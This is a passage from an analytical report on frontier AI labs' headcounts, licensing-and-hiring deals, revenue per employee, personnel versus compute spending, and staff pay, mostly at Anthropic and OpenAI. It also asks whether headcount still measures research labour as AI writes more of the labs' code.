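| Zhipu | June 2025 | 883 |
| MiniMax | September 2025 | 385 |
| Moonshot | late 2025 | about 300 |
| DeepSeek | early 2025 | fewer than 200 |

The four Chinese labs together had fewer than 1,800 people, about three-quarters of Anthropic's staff. The gap in research staff was probably smaller, because Anthropic and OpenAI were building large sales forces. Zhipu's 657 research and development staff would have been a substantial research group at either company.

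Headcount comparisons understate how many people worked on AI in China, because the Chinese labs that can be counted are mostly start-ups. Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, also build leading models, and their AI teams can draw on very large parent companies. Epoch AI describes Alibaba as a company of high interest, but its database does not cover Alibaba because too little data is available.

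### How many people moved through licensing-and-hiring deals?

In a licensing-and-hiring deal, a large company licenses a start-up's technology and hires its key staff without buying the company. Several such deals took place in 2024 and 2025. The companies rarely gave exact numbers, so most of the counts below come from press reports at the time.

| Deal | Date | People who moved |
|---|---|---|
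| Microsoft and Inflection | March 2024 | most of about 70 employees |
| Amazon and Adept | June 2024 | co-founders and part of the team, exact number unknown |
| Google and Character.AI | August 2024 | about 30 of 130 employees |
| Google and Windsurf | July 2025 | about 40 |
| Meta and Scale AI | June 2025 | the chief executive and a small number of others |

Meta's deal with Scale AI, a data annotation company, differs from the others because Meta also paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake. Meta seems to have made the deal mainly to recruit Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, who became head of Meta Superintelligence Labs. Scale kept operating, and Meta did not absorb its workforce.

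Inflection's case was closer to a takeover, though not formally one. According to the slide series *LLM History Series*, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of both Inflection and DeepMind, moved to Microsoft with most of Inflection's senior staff to run a new division, Microsoft AI. Neither this move nor the Adept deal, in which Adept's staff went to Amazon, added to the headcounts of the labs covered here.

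The deals brought Google and Meta too few people to explain much of their growth. The 30 or so people from Character.AI were about 1% of the 3,100 Google DeepMind added between 2023 and March 2025. The Windsurf team arrived after that count, but even if it had been included, the 70 people from the two start-ups would have made up little more than 2% of the increase. Moving existing Google teams into the division had a far larger effect. None of the five deals directly added staff at OpenAI or Anthropic.

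The deals mattered more for which people moved than for how many did. Noam Shazeer, a former Google researcher who co-founded Character.AI, returned to Google through the 2024 deal and became one of the leaders of Gemini. Nolan reports that he left for OpenAI in June 2026.

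## How did staff numbers compare with revenue, pay and compute spending?

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, revenue grew fastest, compute spending came next and headcount grew slowest. Compute spending is what a lab pays for the computing power to develop its models and run them for customers. The three grew at such different rates that the ratio between any two of them in one year is a poor guide to the next.

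### Revenue per employee

Revenue per employee is a company's revenue over twelve months divided by its headcount. The result depends heavily on which revenue figure is used. The revenue in a company's accounts is what it earned in a given period. Run-rate revenue is recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a full year.

Anthropic's published revenue figures now go back to 2023. *AI: Anthropic's S-1* (Parekh, 2026) gives $41 million for that year and $386 million for 2024, and the research firm Sacra gives $4.585 billion for 2025. According to capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion comes from audited accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified. For OpenAI's revenue in earlier years, there are only press reports. The New York Times reported that the company expected $3.7 billion in 2024, and The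 Information reported a run-rate of $1.6 billion at the end of 2023.

| Lab and period | Revenue | Headcount and date | Revenue per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | $1.6 billion (run-rate) | 770, November 2023 | $2.1 million |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $3.7 billion (forecast for the year) | 1,700, October 2024 | $2.2 million |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.07 billion (accounts) | 3,400–3,900, end of 2025 | $3.4–3.8 million |
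| Anthropic, 2023 | $41 million (accounts) | 300, late 2023 | $0.14 million |
| Anthropic, 2024 | $386 million (accounts) | 940, end of 2024 | $0.41 million |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.585 billion (accounts) | 2,350, end of 2025 | $1.95 million |
| Anthropic, year to September 2026 | $35.28 billion (accounts) | 5,300, 30 September 2026 | $6.66 million |

OpenAI earned more revenue per employee than Anthropic in all three calendar years. OpenAI's figure appears flat between 2023 and 2024 because the data mix year-end run-rate with revenue earned during the year. After a year of fast growth, the run-rate is well above that year's revenue.

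EconoTimes reported that Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million in the twelve months to September 2025 to more than $6.6 million a year later. The second figure is consistent with Anthropic's revenue and a headcount of 5,300. Revenue was $2.04 billion in the last quarter of 2025 ($4.585 billion for the year minus $2.545 billion for the first nine months) and $33.242 billion in the first nine months of 2026. That totals $35.28 billion, or $6.66 million per employee. Sacra reports that Anthropic's largest customers paid $26.1 billion over those twelve months, 74% of the total, which implies the same revenue.

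The earlier figure of $1.4 million in revenue per employee is also consistent with the company's headcount. Revenue in the twelve months to September 2025 was between $2.5 billion and $2.9 billion, depending on how much of 2024's revenue fell in the last quarter. At $1.4 million per employee, that implies 1,800 to 2,100 employees, which is between the headcounts of about 940 at the end of 2024 and about 2,300 by early December 2025.

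### Do these ratios show exceptional productivity?

Using a run-rate instead of the revenue in the accounts can easily double revenue per employee. A run-rate is what a company would earn in a year if sales stayed at their latest level, so it includes revenue not yet earned. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts Anthropic's run-rate at $1 billion in December 2024 and $9 billion at the end of 2025. Dividing by headcount on those dates gives $1.1 million and $3.8 million per employee, compared with $0.41 million and $1.95 million from the accounts.

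Fast hiring, by contrast, lowers the ratio. The $6.66 million figure divides a whole year's revenue by the year-end headcount of 5,300, which includes many people who had only just joined. Interpolating between the known counts gives an average headcount of about 3,200 for the year, or about $11 million in revenue per employee.

Neither version includes everyone whose work produced the revenue. Headcount leaves out contractors, including many data annotators. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Employees of those companies therefore probably do some of the selling.

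The cost of computing power matters most. An AI lab must pay for the chips that run its models before it can spend revenue on staff, whereas a consultancy can spend most of its revenue on staff. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, $2.7 billion more than its revenue. That shortfall was about $1.2 million per employee.

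By September 2026, however, Anthropic's revenue exceeded its compute spending. It had spent about $21.8 billion on compute over the previous twelve months, which left $13.5 billion of revenue, or $2.6 million per employee. Deducting all compute spending is a strict test, because much of the computing power went into models that the company had yet to sell. Parekh calculated that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Revenue per employee grew because demand for Claude rose much faster than the number of people needed to build and sell it. But the figure of $6.6 million per employee, before compute spending is deducted, is a poor measure of how productive those people were compared with workers in industries that need fewer machines.

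### How did staff costs compare with compute spending?

Personnel expense is the total cost a company records for its staff, in cash and in shares. Stock-based compensation is the part given as shares or rights to shares, which the company records as an expense even though it spends no cash.

Anthropic's personnel expense was $3.152 billion in the first half of 2026, up 486% from a year earlier, according to EconoTimes. That implies about $0.54 billion in the first half of 2025. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that compute and infrastructure expense rose from $2.334 billion to $8.945 billion over the same period. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) gives the staff cost for the third quarter of 2026, and Sacra gives the compute cost for that quarter.

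| Period | Compute and infrastructure | Personnel expense | Compute per dollar of personnel expense |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $2.334 billion | about $0.54 billion | $4.30 |
| First half of 2026 | $8.945 billion | $3.152 billion | $2.80 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $9.863 billion | about $1.7 billion | $5.80 |

On these figures, Anthropic shifted its spending towards staff in the year to mid-2026 and then sharply back towards compute. The first shift came mainly from stock-based compensation, which rose by $1.9 billion between the two half-years, while cash pay rose by $510 million. If stock-based compensation had stayed at its 2025 level, personnel expense would have been about $1.25 billion and compute would have cost about seven times as much as staff. The shift back towards compute came from the $5.0 billion of computing power that Anthropic rented under short-term contracts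 in the third quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as saying that this costs "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its longer contracts.

For full years, Anthropic's accounts give an upper limit on staff costs: total operating expenses minus compute. That limit was $5.3 billion in 2025, out of operating expenses of $12.65 billion. In 2024 it was about $0.9 billion, against compute spending of about $2.4 billion. Compute therefore cost at least 2.6 times as much as staff in 2024 and at least 1.4 times as much in 2025. The true ratios were probably well above these minimums, because the limits also include legal costs, marketing and all other non-compute expenses. Even these limits were hard to establish before the S-1. Epoch AI published a breakdown of spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Zhipu, but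 could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses.

Compute spending per employee shows the trend more clearly because it doesn't depend on how the company values its shares. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts the company's 2023 compute spending at $433 million. Based on year-end headcount, that was $1.4 million per employee, rising to $2.6 million in 2024 and $3.1 million in 2025.

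OpenAI's ratio of compute spending to pay also depends on whether share awards count as pay. For 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the company spent about $7 billion on compute, and The Information reported that it expected to pay about $700 million in salaries, a ratio of ten to one before stock-based compensation. For 2025, The Wall Street Journal calculated that OpenAI's stock-based compensation averaged about $1.5 million per employee, which would total $5 billion to $6 billion. OpenAI's costs that year were $34 billion, and close to half of that went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power, according to capefearadvisors. OpenAI therefore paid Microsoft roughly three dollars for every dollar of share awards, and adding salaries would lower the ratio further. The payments to Microsoft are only a rough measure of compute spending, because they probably include Microsoft's share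 of OpenAI's revenue, and OpenAI also bought computing power elsewhere.

### What share of a model's cost was staff?

Staff made up a larger share of costs in an older estimate. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated the cost of developing four models: OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra. Research and development staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total with share awards included, and 19% to 33% without them. Most of the rest was hardware, and energy was a few per cent.

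According to the 2026 filing, staff made up 26% of Anthropic's combined personnel and compute spending in the first half of 2026, up from 19% a year earlier. This company-wide share is not directly comparable with the 2024 study by Cottier and colleagues, which counted the people who worked on a particular model and the computing power for its experiments and final training run. The study included chip costs only for the part of the chips' useful life that each model used up. A company-wide figure adds salespeople, lawyers and managers, which raises the staff share, and the computing power that serves customers, which lowers it. As a lab's sales grow, the cost of serving customers can push down the staff share even if the mix of people and machines in research stays the same. The number of customers may therefore be the main reason the staff share is lower in the filing than in the study,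 rather than machines replacing researchers.

### How much did the labs pay each person?

Kabir calculated that Anthropic's staff cost an average of $106,920 per person per month in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.3 million a year. This figure is the total staff cost divided by the 5,300 people employed at the end of the quarter. Dividing by an interpolated average headcount of about 4,600 instead gives about $1.5 million a year.

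Headcount growth explains only about half of the rise in Anthropic's personnel expense, although the company attributed the rise to it. Average headcount grew about 2.4-fold, from roughly 1,200 in the first half of 2025 to 2,900 in the first half of 2026. Personnel expense grew 5.9-fold, so the recorded cost per person must also have risen about 2.4-fold, from around $0.9 million a year to $2.2 million. It later fell to about $1.5 million, which suggests that the first half of 2026 included some unusual charges. These may have come from a share sale in February, when Anthropic let employees sell between $5 billion and $6 billion of their shares, because a company may have to record part of such a sale as pay.

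The accounts of OpenAI's UK company show the split between cash and shares more clearly. Ingham (2026) reports in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* that the company employed an average of 110 people that year.

| OpenAI's UK company, 2025 | Total | Per employee |
|---|---|---|
| Wages and salaries | £87.3 million | £0.79 million |
| Stock-based compensation | £168 million | £1.53 million |
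| All staff costs | £258 million | £2.3 million |

Total staff costs were £60.7 million in 2024, so they more than quadrupled in a year. Share awards made up almost two-thirds of staff costs in 2025. These averages may not be typical of OpenAI as a whole, because a small office with many researchers can have much higher average pay.

A rising share price can increase recorded pay even if a company offers new hires the same number of shares as before. Suppose a company promises an engineer 1,000 shares over four years when each share is worth $100. It normally values the award on the day it makes the promise and records $25,000 a year. If the share price then rises to $500 and the company promises the next engineer 1,000 shares, it records $125,000 a year for the same job. The first engineer's recorded pay stays at $25,000 a year, although those shares are now worth five times as much. A company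 that sets awards in dollars avoids this effect because it would give the second engineer fewer shares.

Anthropic's valuation rose nearly 16-fold, from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026, according to Sacra. Granting the same number of shares would therefore have added far more to recorded expenses by the end of that period. The published totals don't show how much of the $1.9 billion increase came from the higher share price and how much from new staff or more generous awards. Personnel expense is therefore a poor guide to hiring, as are Google DeepMind's staff costs.

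Average pay also hides large differences between employees. In June 2025, Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million, though as a rival employer he had reason to make Meta's offers sound excessive. Kabir mentions a researcher who joined Meta on a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion and left in September 2026, after one year. That sum is about 60% of what Anthropic recorded for its entire staff in the third quarter of 2026. The researcher probably received much less, because such packages usually pay out over several years and depend on the person staying. A few of them can still raise a lab's average pay, which makes the average a poor guide to what an ordinary engineer earns.

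### How fast did headcount, compute spending and revenue grow?

You found that compute spending had been growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. The other growth factors in the table use the headcounts and revenues given above.

| Annual growth factor | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 2.8 (end of 2023 to end of 2025) | 2.0–2.2 (November 2023 to end of 2025) |
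| Compute spending | about 4 | about 3 |
| Revenue | 10.6 (2023 to 2025) | 3.5 (2024 to 2025) |

Anthropic's revenue growth factor is high in large part because its revenue started at only $41 million. The company has warned that it expects growth to slow, and OpenAI's factor of 3.5 is closer to what a lab with an established product might achieve.

The comparison between headcount and compute spending is more relevant to forecasts of AI progress. At both companies, compute spending per employee rose by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.5 a year, roughly doubling every two years. A forecast that assumes research staff and computing power grew at the same rate would therefore be wrong about one of them. The difference within research may be smaller or larger, since much of the computing power served customers and many of the new employees worked in sales.

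### Does headcount still measure research labour?

According to Anthropic's S-1, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. If software did much of the work that employees used to do, headcount would miss a growing share of the lab's research labour.

Anthropic's plans suggest that it expects this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. According to Rijo, the company also told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI, which implies that it had not yet done so.

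The amount of code is a weak measure of research because AI makes long programs easy to produce, and an engineer still has to decide what to build and check whether it works.

Anthropic also kept hiring, more than doubling its staff between February and September 2026, by which time Claude was writing most of its code. It listed hiring and retaining staff among the possible uses of the money from its share sale. Many of the new employees were probably in sales, so this is only modest evidence that researchers were still scarce. High pay is also ambiguous, because it may mean that people remain hard to replace or that AI tools have made each good researcher more valuable.

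The problem is small for most of 2020–2025. Anthropic released Claude Code, its programming tool, in February 2025, and uses 2024 as the baseline for its own comparisons. Headcounts up to the end of 2024 should therefore measure human research labour about as well as they ever did, but those for 2025 need more caution.

From 2026, some research labour appears in compute spending rather than headcount. In September of that year, according to Sacra, Anthropic had about 950 Claude agents search biological datasets for 21 hours, which helped to identify an enzyme system whose function is still under investigation. The agents processed 210 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Even at the $50 per million tokens that Anthropic charges customers for text written by its Fable 5.1 model, this would cost $10,500, or about two working days of an average Anthropic employee's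 recorded pay.
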